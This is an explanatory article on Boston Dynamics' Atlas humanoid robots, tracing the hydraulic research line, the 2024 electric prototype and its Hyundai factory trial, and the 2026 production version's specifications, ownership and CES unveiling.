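# The production version of Boston Dynamics' electric Atlas: design and specifications

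## What Atlas is, and the terms its specifications use

Atlas is a humanoid robot that Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company, builds for work in factories and warehouses. On 5 January 2026, at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, the company and its owner, the South Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor Group, presented the first version of Atlas intended for customers. Boston Dynamics (2026) announced the same day that production would begin immediately at its Boston headquarters. All the robots due to ship in 2026 were already committed to either Hyundai's training centre for robots in Georgia or the AI laboratory Google DeepMind.

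### Three machines, one name

The name goes back to 2013, and Boston Dynamics has since given it to three quite different designs.

The hydraulic Atlas was a line of research robots whose joints were driven by pressurized oil. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for the first one, which was intended for search and rescue and drew its power through a cable. Later versions carried a battery and became famous through videos of parkour, dancing and backflips. Boston Dynamics retired the line in April 2024.

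A day later the company showed an all-electric successor, the electric prototype. Its engineers used this machine to work out how a humanoid could do a real factory job, beginning with part sequencing, which means placing car parts in the order the assembly line will need them. In its history of the robot, Boston Dynamics recounts taking it to Hyundai's car factory in Georgia in the autumn of 2025, with the CBS programme *60 Minutes* as a guest. However, TechRadar's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robot is now a product* (2026) describes the prototype as still mainly a research machine.

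The production Atlas is the January 2026 robot that Boston Dynamics calls the product version. It is a new design rather than the prototype with a new exterior. In *Trends in Robotics*, a webinar on the new hardware, the company's designers described the prototype as "really just designed for performance". The production robot also had to be easy to repair, safe for people to handle and able to work around the clock.

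| | Hydraulic Atlas | Electric prototype | Production Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2013 to April 2024 | From April 2024 | From January 2026 |
| What moves the joints | Pressurised oil | Electric motors | Electric motors |
| Purpose | Research | Research and a first factory test | Work for customers |
| Height and weight | About 1.5 m and 80 to 85 kg (later versions) | 5 ft 9 in (1.75 m) and 200 lb (91 kg), according to CBS | 1.9 m and 90 kg, according to Boston Dynamics |

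Much reporting confuses these machines, partly because they appeared so close together. Robotics 24/7's *CES 2026* (2026) records that *60 Minutes* featured Atlas on 4 January 2026. That robot was 5 feet 9 inches tall, and the companies unveiled the 6-foot-3 production robot the next day. At CES, the Atlas that walked on stage was a prototype that a person controlled remotely, while the production Atlas was a static model. SiliconANGLE's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics join forces to bring humanoid robots to factories* (2026) confused the two, giving the production robot's height for the one that came out to greet the audience.

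Other mistakes seem to come from the older hydraulic robots. Humanoid Index's *Atlas (Electric) by Boston Dynamics*, an entry in an online catalogue, lists the electric robot as 152 cm tall with 28 joint movements. The height matches the later hydraulic robots, and the 28 joint movements match the hydraulic robot of 2013. A figure for "Atlas" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which Atlas it describes.

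### Joints, loads and reach

An actuator is the unit that moves a joint. In the electric robots, it consists of a motor, gears, sensors and electronics. A small electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and the gears trade speed for force. Actuators make up much of the production robot's body. According to the engineers in the Boston Dynamics webinar, most of the rest is simple structure connecting the actuators.

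Torque is turning force, measured in newton-metres. It equals the force multiplied by its distance from the axis of the joint. Gravity pulls on a 10 kg car part with about 98 newtons. If a robot holds the part half a metre out from its shoulder, measured horizontally, the shoulder actuator has to supply 98 × 0.5 = 49 newton-metres, plus whatever the arm's own weight requires. Holding the part at half that distance halves the torque needed for it, which is why people carry heavy boxes against the chest.

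Payload, the weight a robot can lift or carry, therefore depends on how far from the body the robot holds the load. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists three payload limits for the production robot: 50 kg "instant", 30 kg "sustained" and 20 kg with one hand. It does not state how far from the body the robot can hold those loads, or how long "instant" lasts. It also gives no torque figures, so readers cannot calculate the strength of a particular joint from these limits.

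The company doesn't explain in the sheet why the limit for continuous work is lower than the momentary one, but the most likely reason is heat. A motor's torque rises roughly in proportion to the electric current through it, while the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces about four times the heat. A motor can withstand that for a few seconds and then has to cool down. Holding a load still also heats the motor, because the current has to keep flowing even when nothing moves (unless the joint has a brake). The engineers in the webinar treated heat as one of the hard problems of the design.

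A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a robot can move, usually one joint axis. A door hinge has one, and a human shoulder has three, because the upper arm can swing forwards, swing sideways and twist. An arm needs at least six to put its hand at any point within range and at any angle, because an object in space has three coordinates of position and three of orientation. An arm with more than six can use different postures for the same grip, which helps when a shelf or a car door is in the way.

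Boston Dynamics lists 56 degrees of freedom for the production Atlas. The specification sheet does not split this total between the body and the hands, which makes comparison with other robots risky because a dexterous hand can add many small joints. A higher count is not necessarily better, since each extra movement generally requires another actuator, which adds weight and expense and can break. The engineers recalled a long argument over whether the head needed to nod, because nodding required a separate actuator.

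The count also doesn't show each joint's range of motion, which is how far it can turn. One of the engineers explained this with a snow angel. A person lying in the snow can sweep their arms up until they meet the head and down until they meet the hips, and the sweep between is the range in that plane. Some robot joints have no such stops and can keep turning past 360 degrees, which engineers call continuous rotation. Robert Playter, then the chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said in an interview about the electric prototype, EMSNow's *Boston Dynamics’ Robert Playter on the New Atlas*, that these joints let a robot face the other way without the series of small steps a person would need.

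Reach is the distance at which a robot can still get its hand or tool to something. Manufacturers usually measure it outwards from the base for an arm on a fixed base, but a walking robot has no fixed base. Boston Dynamics states a reach of 2.3 m for the production Atlas and does not define the term in the specification sheet. The figure is greater than the robot's height, so it cannot be the length of an arm. It is most likely the height above the floor that the hands can get to, though it could also be the span between the outstretched hands.

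### Standing on two legs

A table stays up because its centre of mass, the point where its weight effectively acts, is above the area between its legs. A humanoid standing still must also keep its centre of mass above its area of support, but that area is much smaller, covering only the soles of its feet and the floor between them. When the robot lifts one foot to take a step, the area shrinks to a single sole. Walking repeatedly moves the centre of mass outside this area, and the robot must place its next foot in time to avoid falling.

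A robot that starts to tip has little time to correct its lean. In the simplest model, the robot is a weight on top of a stick that pivots at the ankle. If the weight sits at height *h*, and *g* is the acceleration of gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), a small lean θ follows θ″ = (*g*/*h*) θ. The further the stick leans, the faster its fall accelerates, so the lean grows exponentially, with a time constant of √(*h*/*g*). For a robot 1.9 m tall, a centre of mass at 1 m is a reasonable guess, which gives a time constant of 0.32 seconds. A stick that starts at rest with a lean of one degree leans 2.5 degrees after half a second and more than 11 degrees after a full second.

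A robot can keep its balance by pushing against the floor with its ankles, swinging its arms and trunk, or taking a step. Its control system has to measure the lean and respond many times a second for as long as the robot is on its feet. Switching from hydraulics to electric motors added to this work. The Robot Report notes that hydraulic pressure made the old Atlas's joints stiff, whereas the electric robot's motors have to make constant corrections to hold the body rigid.

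Carrying a load makes it harder for a humanoid to balance. Suppose a 90 kg robot holds a 30 kg part half a metre in front of its own centre of mass. The combined centre of mass is then 30/120 × 0.5 = 0.125 m further forward, about half the length of a man's foot. Unless the robot leans back or shifts its hips, it is close to toppling over its toes. A humanoid's payload therefore depends on its balance as well as the strength of its arms, unlike that of an arm bolted to a base. In an emergency, a fixed arm can brake its joints and stay where it is, but a humanoid that freezes in mid-stride is likely to fall over.

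Boston Dynamics thinks the advantages of legs outweigh these drawbacks. Alberto Rodriguez, the company's director of robot behaviour for Atlas, argued to Koetsier in *Boston Dynamics* that legs suit many real workplaces better than wheels.

### Who owns Boston Dynamics

Hyundai Motor Group completed its purchase of 80 per cent of Boston Dynamics from the Japanese investor SoftBank on 21 June 2021 (Hyundai Motor Group, 2021). SoftBank's remaining 20 per cent shrank to 9.65 per cent as Hyundai put in new capital, and the Hyundai side bought that stake in 2026. Boston Dynamics now belongs to companies of the group and its executive chair, Chung Euisun. In *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect*, Lee (2026) put Chung's personal share after the purchase at 25 per cent.

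Reports disagree on when that happened because the purchase had two stages. Under an agreement signed in 2020, SoftBank held a put option, the right to make Hyundai buy its remaining shares. On 16 July 2026, Nam (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*, reported that SoftBank had exercised the option and that Hyundai was still reviewing the acquisition. Headlines from that month such as Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* were therefore early. A third-quarter filing by Hyundai Glovis, the group's logistics company and one of the buyers, shows that the deal closed between July and September. Byun (2026), in *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics*, reported on the filing on 17 November but did not give the exact closing day.

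Boston Dynamics belongs to the same corporate group as a main supplier and the main customer for Atlas, which affects how to read claims about the robot. Hyundai Mobis, the group's parts maker, is to supply the actuators, and Hyundai's factories are to be the largest early user.

### Where the figures come from

Most of the published figures for the production Atlas come from its maker, Boston Dynamics. The main ones are in a two-page specification sheet dated 23 December 2025 and labeled "SalesSheet". The sheet is meant for prospective buyers and includes an address for the sales department, but no description of how the figures were measured. The company's press release and posts repeat many of the same figures and add dates and plans.

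The engineers' accounts are company material too, but they are often more informative because engineers like to talk about what went wrong or what they had to give up. Boston Dynamics advertises a 360-degree camera view in the specification sheet. In the company's hardware webinar on 18 March 2026, its engineers explained that the handles on the robot's back, which give people a safe place to grip it, block the cameras at certain angles, and that the robot has to move to see past them. Both descriptions are fair, but the engineers' is more useful to someone working beside the robot.

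Press reports are most useful for events, such as the ownership deal or what happened on stage. For specifications, they mostly repeat the maker's numbers, sometimes at second hand. Carscoops, for instance, cites *The Wall Street Journal* for a height of 190 cm, a weight of 198 pounds and lifting limits of 110 and 66 pounds, all of which match the sheet. Such agreement shows that journalists copied the numbers correctly, but it doesn't independently confirm them.

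The numbers may also change. In the webinar, the engineers said they were still developing parts of the hardware and expected to revise the robot over its next few versions as they learned from the first installations. The January press release that announced the product version still listed Atlas as "currently in development" in its standard paragraph about the company.

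## The hydraulic Atlas and why it was retired in 2024

Outside engineers have written a good deal about the hydraulic Atlas because seven teams each had one to program for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, starting in the summer of 2013. In this disaster-response contest, robots had to drive a vehicle, open doors and cut through a wall. Some of the teams later described the robot in technical papers, so its specifications don't depend on Boston Dynamics alone. The papers also record what it was like to keep one running.

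### How oil moves a joint

A hydraulic robot has one central pump, whereas an electric robot has a motor at every joint. The pump draws oil from a reservoir and forces it into a supply line. In the Atlas at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, an electric pump kept the oil at 2,300 pounds per square inch (psi), more than 150 times atmospheric pressure (Dafarra, 2020, *Predictive Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robot Locomotion*). An accumulator, a vessel that stores oil under pressure, helped keep the supply steady.

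The supply line leads to a valve for each joint, and each valve connects to a cylinder that a piston divides into two chambers. When the valve opens in one direction, high-pressure oil enters one chamber and pushes the piston. A rod fixed to the piston pushes or pulls on the limb a few centimetres from the joint's axis. The oil on the other side of the piston flows back to the reservoir through a return line at low pressure. Opening the valve in the opposite direction reverses the motion, and closing it traps the oil on both sides, which holds the joint in place. Some hydraulic joints have a vane instead of a piston. The vane is a flat blade that the oil pushes around inside a round housing, turning the joint's shaft directly.

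The force on a piston equals the pressure multiplied by the piston's area. Take a piston 2 cm across, a size chosen here for illustration. Its area is π × 0.01² = 0.000314 square metres, and 2,300 psi is about 15.9 million newtons per square metre, so the force is 15,900,000 × 0.000314, or about 5,000 newtons. That is the weight of half a tonne, from a cylinder not much thicker than a broom handle. If the rod acts 5 cm from the joint's axis, it produces 250 newton-metres of torque, five times what a shoulder needs to hold a 10 kg part half a metre away. Doubling the piston's diameter would quadruple the force. (The piston pulls a little less strongly than it pushes, because the rod takes up some of the area on one side.)

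Atlas had no force sensors in its joints, so its software used the oil pressure in each piston's chambers to calculate how hard the piston was pushing. Friction in the seals and in the moving oil distorted the result. According to Dafarra, the IHMC team had to correct for this before the robot could control the force at its feet well enough to walk.

### Specifications from 2013 to 2021

The first Atlas, as DARPA (2013) presented it, was 6 feet 2 inches (1.88 m) tall, weighed 330 pounds (150 kg) and had 28 hydraulic joints. *Optimization-based Locomotion Planning, Estimation, and Control Design for the Atlas Humanoid Robot* (Kuindersma, Deits and colleagues, 2015), a paper by the MIT team, lists six joints in each leg, six in each arm, three in the back and one in the neck, and gives the weight as 155 kg without hands. The onboard pump got its electricity through a tether, which also carried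 distilled water for cooling and a fibre-optic line to an outside computer.

Boston Dynamics rebuilt the robot for the 2015 finals, where the rules banned cables. DARPA's *Upgraded Atlas Robot to Go Wireless as the Stakes Are Raised* (2015) reports that 75 per cent of the robot was new, with only the lower legs and feet carried over. A 3.7 kilowatt-hour battery powered the pump for about an hour of mixed work. The lower arms became electric, and each arm gained a joint, which brought the robot's total to 30.

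Published weights for the rebuilt robot differ by about 30 kg. DARPA gave 156.5 kg before the teams received their robots. Kuindersma and colleagues at MIT found that the upgrade added about 25 kg to their 155 kg machine, and *Bipedal Humanoid Hardware Design* (Ficht and Behnke, 2021), a review, lists 182 kg. A weight of about 180 kg is probably more accurate, because the MIT team had used both versions. Dafarra gives 150 kg for the 30-joint robot at IHMC. That figure may exclude the battery, since the robot was running from a tether, or it may date from 2013.

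Counts of degrees of freedom also vary, sometimes because they include more than the robot's joints. *A Topological Approach to Gait Generation for Biped Robots* (2020) uses a model of Atlas with 34 degrees of freedom. Of these, 28 are joints, the relevant number for a buyer comparing robots. The other six are the position and orientation of the whole body, which a walking robot's software has to track because the robot isn't fixed to the floor. The MIT team's controller followed 68 quantities, a position and a speed for each of the 34 degrees of freedom.

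In February 2016 Boston Dynamics showed a much smaller Atlas. *Next Generation of Boston Dynamics ATLAS Robot* (Ackerman, 2016) reported the company's initial description of it as about 5 feet 9 inches (1.75 m) tall and 180 pounds (82 kg). Later accounts give 1.5 m and 80 kg. *Evolution of Boston Dynamics Atlas Robot* (Heney, 2018) reports that Aaron Saunders, then the company's vice-president of engineering, gave those later figures at a hydraulics conference in Germany in March 2018, along with 28 degrees of freedom and a running time of 30 to 60 minutes. The early height may have been a mistake or may describe an earlier build. Coincidentally, CBS gave the same height for the electric prototype.

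Much of the size reduction came from building the hydraulics into the structure. Saunders said each leg combined its frame, oil passages and actuator cylinders in a single 3D-printed piece. Lighter legs mattered because most of a walking robot's power goes into swinging its legs forward and stopping them. Another printed part, in the middle of the body, held the power unit, which turned electricity into oil pressure and delivered nearly a kilowatt per kilogram.

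In August 2021, a company video listed the robot as 1.5 m tall and 190 pounds (about 85 kg), with only 20 degrees of freedom. Without a breakdown by limb like MIT's, it is hard to tell whether Boston Dynamics had removed eight joints since 2018 or had counted them differently. The figure of 28 is reliable for the 2013 robot, but it is doubtful for the version that did parkour.

### Leaks, noise and repairs

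A hydraulic leak could stop the robot within seconds. Boston Dynamics' *Build It, Break It, Fix It* describes a day of filming on a parkour course when Atlas landed a long jump and was coming down three steps as pink hydraulic fluid shot out of its left knee. The robot staggered on briefly and collapsed. Bill Washburn, a senior technician, found a dent in one of the hoses, possibly from an earlier fall. The hose was rated for 3,000 psi and would normally have burst only near 10,000, so the dent had weakened it considerably.

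Smaller leaks were routine. Scott Kuindersma, first author of the MIT paper and later senior director of robotics research at Boston Dynamics, recalled that the old lab had "a thin coat of oil on it at all times" (Oitzman, 2025, *Behind the scenes*). The company used a non-toxic, vegetable-based fluid, but any oil on a factory floor is a slipping hazard.

Hoses also restrict movement because they have to bend wherever they cross a joint. Ficht and Behnke blame them for reduced mobility and for leaks over time. Continuous rotation was also impractical for piston-driven joints, because a rod pushing on a lever can swing it through only part of a circle.

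The early robots were so loud that everyone nearby had to wear hearing protection, according to the same review. The new pump in 2015 made Atlas much quieter, though its main purpose was to save energy.

Moving the piston from the earlier example at 0.2 metres per second takes about 63 millilitres of oil a second, and supplying that oil at 2,300 psi takes about 1,000 watts. If the limb needs only 1,000 newtons of force instead of the full 5,000, only 200 watts do useful work, and the other 800 turn into heat as the oil squeezes through the partly open valve. Halving the supply pressure would cut the total to 500 watts and still provide more force than the limb needs.

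For this reason, the 2015 pump could vary its pressure. Gill Pratt, who managed the challenge for DARPA, expected operators to use medium pressure for most work and short bursts of full pressure for heavy tasks. Even so, emptying a 3.7 kilowatt-hour battery in an hour means an average draw of 3.7 kilowatts. For the smaller robot, Boston Dynamics designed a valve with a coasting mode that let oil pass directly from one side of the piston to the other, so a leg could swing freely without drawing high-pressure oil from the pump.

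Accounts of the robot's reliability differ sharply. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that something on their Atlas failed every few hours or, at best, every few days. Their team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, could not repair the robot and often ran it with broken parts. Ficht and Behnke describe the same model as robust enough to go for months without maintenance, though they agree that only the manufacturer could repair it. Perhaps some robots happened to fail less often, or teams differed in what they counted as a failure. Atkeson and colleagues' account is first-hand and more detailed.

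It also shows that some of the robot's problems came from electric parts rather than hydraulics. Atkeson and colleagues had particular trouble with the new electric forearms, whose motors overheated and shut themselves down. The two forearms rarely worked at the same time. Replacing hydraulics with motors would not by itself make a robot reliable unless the designers also dealt with the heat.

In-house technicians at Boston Dynamics maintained the smaller robots. The company had four of these robots at the time of the parkour filming, two for demonstrations and two for rougher work in the lab. Washburn estimated a roughly 50% chance that both lab robots would get through the day without a repair. He expected to fix the burst hose in half an hour, but a fault inside a leg would have taken about four hours. These figures come from a day of deliberately extreme stunts, and lifting car parts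 would have been gentler on the machine.

Parts for the hydraulic Atlas were hard to obtain. Saunders told his audience in Germany that hardly anyone made high-performance valves small enough for a human-sized robot, so his engineers had designed their own. For the printed legs, they had to find a company willing to finish the inside of a cylinder in a material that nobody had qualified for the purpose. He asked the hydraulics manufacturers in the room for more small components, because Boston Dynamics wanted to do "more robotics and less component development". In the Boston Dynamics webinar, the company's hardware team recalled that the actuators on its older robots also varied from joint to joint. Each extra type is another part to design, test and keep in stock.

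### The change to electric motors

Boston Dynamics announced the retirement of the hydraulic Atlas on 16 April 2024 with a farewell video. Drives & Controls' *Hydraulic humanoid retires and electric successor is revealed* notes that several of the accidents in the video end with fluid gushing from the robot. Freethink's *Boston Dynamics retires dancing Atlas robot* quotes the company as writing that it was time for the robot to "kick back and relax". Boston Dynamics showed the electric prototype on 17 April.

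The company had kept hydraulics for more than a decade because they had several advantages over motors. Hydraulic actuators produce a lot of power for their size. Ficht and Behnke add that they can stop completely under a heavy load without damage and tolerate water and dirt that would ruin an exposed motor. A closed valve also holds a limb in place with little energy, unlike a motor without a brake. Because the actuators share one pump, a leg can draw a large part of the robot's total power for the instant of a jump. The hydraulic Atlas could do backflips and ran at up to about 5.5 miles per hour (2.5 metres per second), according to an engineer in Boston Dynamics' *Ask a Roboticist*.

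Heat and magnetic saturation limit the torque of an electric motor small enough to fit in a robot's knee. Saturation is the point at which the iron in the motor can carry hardly any more magnetism, so extra current adds little torque. High-ratio gears can increase the torque, but they cope badly with the shock of a landing and make it harder to judge the force at the joint from the motor's current. To replace hydraulics, an electric actuator had to be strong, light, quick to respond and able to survive hard landings. Ackerman inferred in 2016 that Boston Dynamics did not yet think motors could meet these demands in a 180-pound robot.

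Motors then improved. In 2021, Ficht and Behnke described a compact actuator from MIT's four-legged Mini Cheetah robot that combined a flat, high-torque motor with a single set of gears at a ratio of only six to one. With so little gearing, the joint yields when struck, and the motor's current gives a good estimate of the force. They thought it was only a matter of time before agile humanoids with such motors became common.

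Robert Playter traced his company's own change of mind to Spot, its four-legged robot. In the interview that EMSNow republished, he recalled that Spot's designers had faced the same choice years earlier and found that light electric motors could be strong and responsive enough. The company developed still more compact actuators for the new Atlas. Playter said a comparison had shown that the electric robot was stronger than the hydraulic one, but he gave no figures, so it isn't clear how large the difference was or whether it held at every joint.

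His other reasons were commercial. The hydraulic Atlas was never for sale, and Saunders admitted in 2018 that it made no money. By 2024 Playter considered the basic research on balancing while carrying things to be essentially done. Engineers had already used the old robot to practise moving car struts while they designed its successor. The company waited to announce its plans until it could see how to turn the work into a product. Its statement on the change cited the success of Spot and of Stretch, its warehouse robot, and named Hyundai's factories as the place to test the new Atlas.

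The company did not mention leaks, noise or repairs in that statement, but they very probably contributed to the decision. A robot that drips oil and needs a technician nearby with spare hoses would be hard to sell to a car factory.

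## The electric prototype and its test in a Hyundai plant, 2024 to 2025

Boston Dynamics introduced the electric prototype on 17 April 2024 with a video of it getting up from the floor by twisting its joints further than human joints can go. In the interview that EMSNow republished, Playter said that nobody had planned the movement. His engineers had built joints with a very wide range of motion and then realized that the robot could stand up that way.

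Most of the joints had new actuators that the company designed itself. Playter told TechCrunch, as quoted in *Boston Dynamics robot goes electric and gets huge upgrades*, that his engineers had "used that package all over the robot". The prototype was also slimmer and much quieter than the hydraulic Atlas. No wires crossed its rotating joints, so its head, trunk and arms could turn all the way round.

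Boston Dynamics promised in its launch statement that the electric Atlas would be stronger than any earlier version and have a broader range of motion. Playter told his interviewer that most of its joints would be stronger than an elite athlete's. Neither claim came with a torque or payload figure. The company did not state a height or weight either, and the figures usually cited for the prototype come from CBS, which reported them 21 months later.

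Playter said the company had so far built only one of the robots, and he expected many more rounds of prototyping before large-scale production. The company was therefore premature in calling it "the first look at a real product". Playter also said nobody had yet proved that a humanoid could pick up any one of a thousand different parts and handle it sensibly.

### Counting the joints

The prototype had 50 degrees of freedom, according to *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing*, an article by Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute about training the robot. The article doesn't include a full breakdown, but it lists seven degrees of freedom for each gripper and 29 for a test stand identical to the robot's upper body.

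The count of 29 joints almost certainly includes the hands, and the count of 50 presumably does too. Subtracting the 14 joints in the two grippers from 29 leaves 15, exactly enough for two seven-joint arms and a head that turns from side to side. If the 29 left out the grippers, each arm would need about 14 joints, which is implausible.

Subtracting 29 from the prototype's 50 degrees of freedom leaves 21 for the legs and trunk. The layout of the 2013 Atlas, with two six-joint legs and a three-joint back, would use only 15. The prototype may have had more joints there, or the other six may be the position and orientation of the whole body, as in the 34-degree-of-freedom model of the hydraulic robot. In the second case, the prototype had 44 powered joints. This uncertainty makes its 50 hard to compare with the production robot's 56.

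### Part sequencing as a job

A car factory builds several models and trim levels on the same line, so one car may need a different part from the car behind it. Suppliers deliver parts in containers that each hold a single variant, so someone has to take the parts out and arrange them on a wheeled dolly in the order of the cars to come. The dolly then goes to the line, where an assembly worker can take the next part without searching for it.

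Suppose the next four cars need a black roof rack, a silver one, another black one and a longer one. The person sequencing them has to visit at least three containers and put each rack in the right slot. If that person swaps two racks, the worker on the line fits the wrong one or has to stop and look for the right one.

The job is also hard on the body. In *Getting Real with Humanoids*, Zachary Jackowski, the general manager for Atlas, describes workers repeatedly lifting, squatting and twisting with heavy parts such as suspension struts. The parts sit in dark compartments behind walls, some near the floor and others at the top of the container. Jackowski expects a complete system to handle thousands of different parts, many of them irregularly shaped. The surroundings also keep changing as full containers arrive and loaded dollies leave.

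This variety explains why the work was still manual. Fixed robot arms work well when the same part arrives in the same place every time. Jackowski notes that if Hyundai hasn't automated a task, there is usually a good reason. A humanoid that could do the job would therefore take on work that the factory's other robots weren't doing.

Boston Dynamics wanted to identify Atlas's work before building the robot in quantity, because it had needed years to find out what customers wanted Spot for. Playter described Spot as "a technology looking for a product". He also doubted that many single repetitive tasks could justify such a complex machine, but sequencing covers a range of picking, carrying and placing tasks.

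Jackowski argues that sequencing offers a return on investment through fewer injuries, better staff retention and higher throughput, but he gives no figure. A factory can measure the return fairly easily by counting how many parts the robot places correctly in an hour and comparing that with a person's output. Sequencing also probably allows more imprecision and delay than assembly. The part only has to reach the right slot, and a robot that pauses for a minute does not stop the line if the dolly is filled far enough ahead.

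Boston Dynamics first showed the prototype doing a simple version of this work with engine covers. The robot received a list of bin locations, and a vision model found the fixtures and bins around it. Boston Dynamics said that no person steered the movements and that the robot could respond when a fixture moved or a cover failed to go in. In a company video from March 2025, Oitzman noticed that the robot was sometimes unsteady with heavy parts. As it pushed them into place, its spine had to correct for the forces coming back through its arms.

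### How engineers taught the prototype

Engineers had programmed most of the hydraulic Atlas's behaviour by hand, but with the prototype they relied much more on demonstrations. An operator puts on a virtual-reality headset, sees through the cameras in the robot's head and does the task with the robot's hands, which move the same distance as the operator's own. The first version of this system worked only while the robot stood still. Trackers on the operator's feet later let the robot step, squat and widen its stance.

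The engineers record many repetitions and use them to train a neural network. The one that Boston Dynamics and Toyota describe has 450 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It takes in camera images, measurements of the robot's posture and a written instruction, and predicts the next 48 small movements, which cover 1.6 seconds. The robot normally carries out the first 24, which take 0.8 seconds, before the network predicts again from new images. A separate control program, which Boston Dynamics had developed through years of work on robot parkour and dancing, turns the predictions into joint movements and keeps the robot balanced.

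The early networks could not cope when a part fell on the floor or the lid of a bin closed. The team recorded demonstrations of how to recover and retrained the network on them, which enabled the robot to handle these mishaps without changes to the underlying program. The team also found that the robot could usually work at 1.5 to 2 times the speed of the demonstrations with little loss in performance, which matters for factory work because people operating a robot through a headset tend to be slow.

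A second method starts from human movement. According to The American Bazaar, Bill Whitaker of CBS did jumping jacks in a motion-capture suit at the company's headquarters. More than 4,000 simulated copies of Atlas then practised the exercise for six hours, on slippery floors and slopes and with stiff joints, until the software found a way to do it with the robot's body, which differs from a human's.

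CBS also watched an operator teach Atlas to stack cups and tie a knot. It is less clear how the robot had learned to sort roof racks. *Atlas Evolution from Research Robot to Industrial Humanoid* (Boston Dynamics, 2026) attributes the robot's factory skills of 2025 to a mixture of simulated practice and demonstrations, but does not separate the two for this task. Boston Dynamics had used a vision model and a specialized grasping program for the engine covers, so the roof-rack system may also have combined several methods.

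### The October 2025 test

Hyundai's plan for the trial became public in the summer. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai's Georgia plant to use Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robot from October* (2025) quoted a Boston Dynamics spokesperson who called the trial "our first proof of concept" and said the task would be part sequencing. The site was the Metaplant, Hyundai's car factory near Savannah, which already had more than 1,000 industrial robots and nearly 1,500 employees.

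*60 Minutes* broadcast Whitaker's report, CBS News' *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory*, on 4 January 2026. It showed a 5-foot-9, 200-pound Atlas in a parts warehouse, sorting roof racks for the assembly line. Plant workers stood watching, according to The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026). Jackowski told Whitaker that Atlas was working autonomously and had never done real work outside the laboratory before. This Atlas was the prototype, which The Decoder calls the "research model". The production robot is 15 cm taller.

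The broadcast is good evidence that the prototype could do the task in a real factory building while it was being filmed, but much weaker evidence that it could do the job day after day. The accounts in The Robot Report, The American Bazaar and eWeek's *Boston Dynamics’ Atlas Humanoid Robot Enters the Factory Floor* (2026) do not include the number of racks it sorted per hour, its error rate, the hours it ran or how often a person stepped in. They also do not establish whether any of the racks ended up on cars. The American Bazaar writes that Atlas "practiced" the sorting, which suggests training more than regular production work.

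Sources differ slightly on how autonomous Atlas was. Weindl, in *Atlas sorts car parts*, writes that it did the work "largely without human assistance", while The Robot Report says it worked without human help. Weindl doesn't explain what the assistance was, and "largely" may only be cautious phrasing. But a robot can choose all its own movements and still need someone to pick up a dropped part or restart it after a fault, and a factory would want to know how often that happens.

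Error rates matter because the work is continuous. If a line built 60 cars an hour and each needed one roof rack, a robot that placed 99 per cent of the racks correctly would still make a mistake about every 100 minutes, or almost five times in an eight-hour shift. Jackowski wrote that a robot that damages parts or often needs help isn't valuable. Korea JoongAng Daily reported a rate of up to 700 boxes an hour for the Stretch warehouse robot, but the October test produced no comparable public figure for Atlas.

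The companies disagreed about how far along the robot was. Heung-soo Kim, Hyundai's head of global strategy, told CBS that Atlas was on track and "so far, it's very successful". Playter said it could be several years before Atlas worked full-time at Hyundai. In CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot*, he agreed that there was a "hype cycle" around humanoids. He said software can advance very quickly, but "building reliable machines takes time", and the robots also have to be affordable. His caution is more convincing because he was about to launch a product and had reason to sound optimistic.

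CBS also filmed the robot falling over while attempting a duck walk. Scott Kuindersma welcomed the fall because such accidents often reveal something the engineers didn't know. That attitude makes sense for a research machine, but a 200-pound robot falling in a warehouse full of people is a hazard.

### What passed to the production robot

In the hardware webinar, Boston Dynamics' designers said every panel on the prototype was functional, though they had made some effort to make it look intentional. The round head began on this machine, and the designers kept it for the production version after getting used to its odd appearance. They also kept continuous rotation as a guiding principle. The company's investment in its own compact actuators carried over too, and the production design went further in using the same actuator in many places.

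The designers gave up much of the prototype's human look in the production robot, whose legs and elbows are visibly unlike a person's. They wanted a humanoid's abilities but not necessarily its form. To avoid pinching people's fingers, they left gaps of at least an inch where parts of the body close on each other, which made the robot taller and wider. There was also a risk that larger cooling fins would add more height. This probably explains some of the difference in height between the prototype and the production robot.

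Boston Dynamics credits laboratory and field testing with shaping the product, but the Metaplant trial can have had little influence on the basic hardware. James Kuzio, one of the engineers in the webinar, joined the company about nine months before the webinar, around the middle of 2025. Before his first day he had seen a life-size printout of the new robot on a colleague's wall and heard the principles behind it, including round-the-clock operation and parts that technicians could swap quickly. Atlas first worked in the factory in October 2025, and the production specification sheet is dated 23 December. The trial could still have led to small changes, but its lessons were probably more useful for the software and later versions of the hardware.

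## What was shown in January 2026, and the published specifications

On 5 January 2026, the day after CBS broadcast its film of the electric prototype, Hyundai Motor Group held a press conference at the Mandalay Bay Convention Center in Las Vegas. It had promised the first public appearance of Boston Dynamics' "new" Atlas, a description that fitted both the prototype and the production version. Both were on the stage, but only the prototype moved.

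### On stage and at the booth

The best account of the event is an Associated Press story, republished as WBUR's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026). Zachary Jackowski welcomed Atlas to the stage "for the first time ever in public". The life-sized electric prototype got up from the floor and walked around for several minutes, sometimes waving to the crowd and swivelling its head like an owl. An engineer piloted it from nearby, but Jackowski said that Atlas would move around on its own in real use. At the end, the prototype swung its arms towards a static blue model of the production Atlas.

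The Atlas that stood up, walked and waved at CES was a prototype, although some accounts credit the production robot with the performance. In its press release, Boston Dynamics (2026) said the live demonstration was of "the prototype version of Atlas", and Hyundai Motor Group (2026) also called the robot a prototype in its closing summary of the show.

Jackowski's "first time ever" is accurate only for the electric Atlas, because spectators had watched hydraulic Atlas robots at the DARPA finals in 2015.

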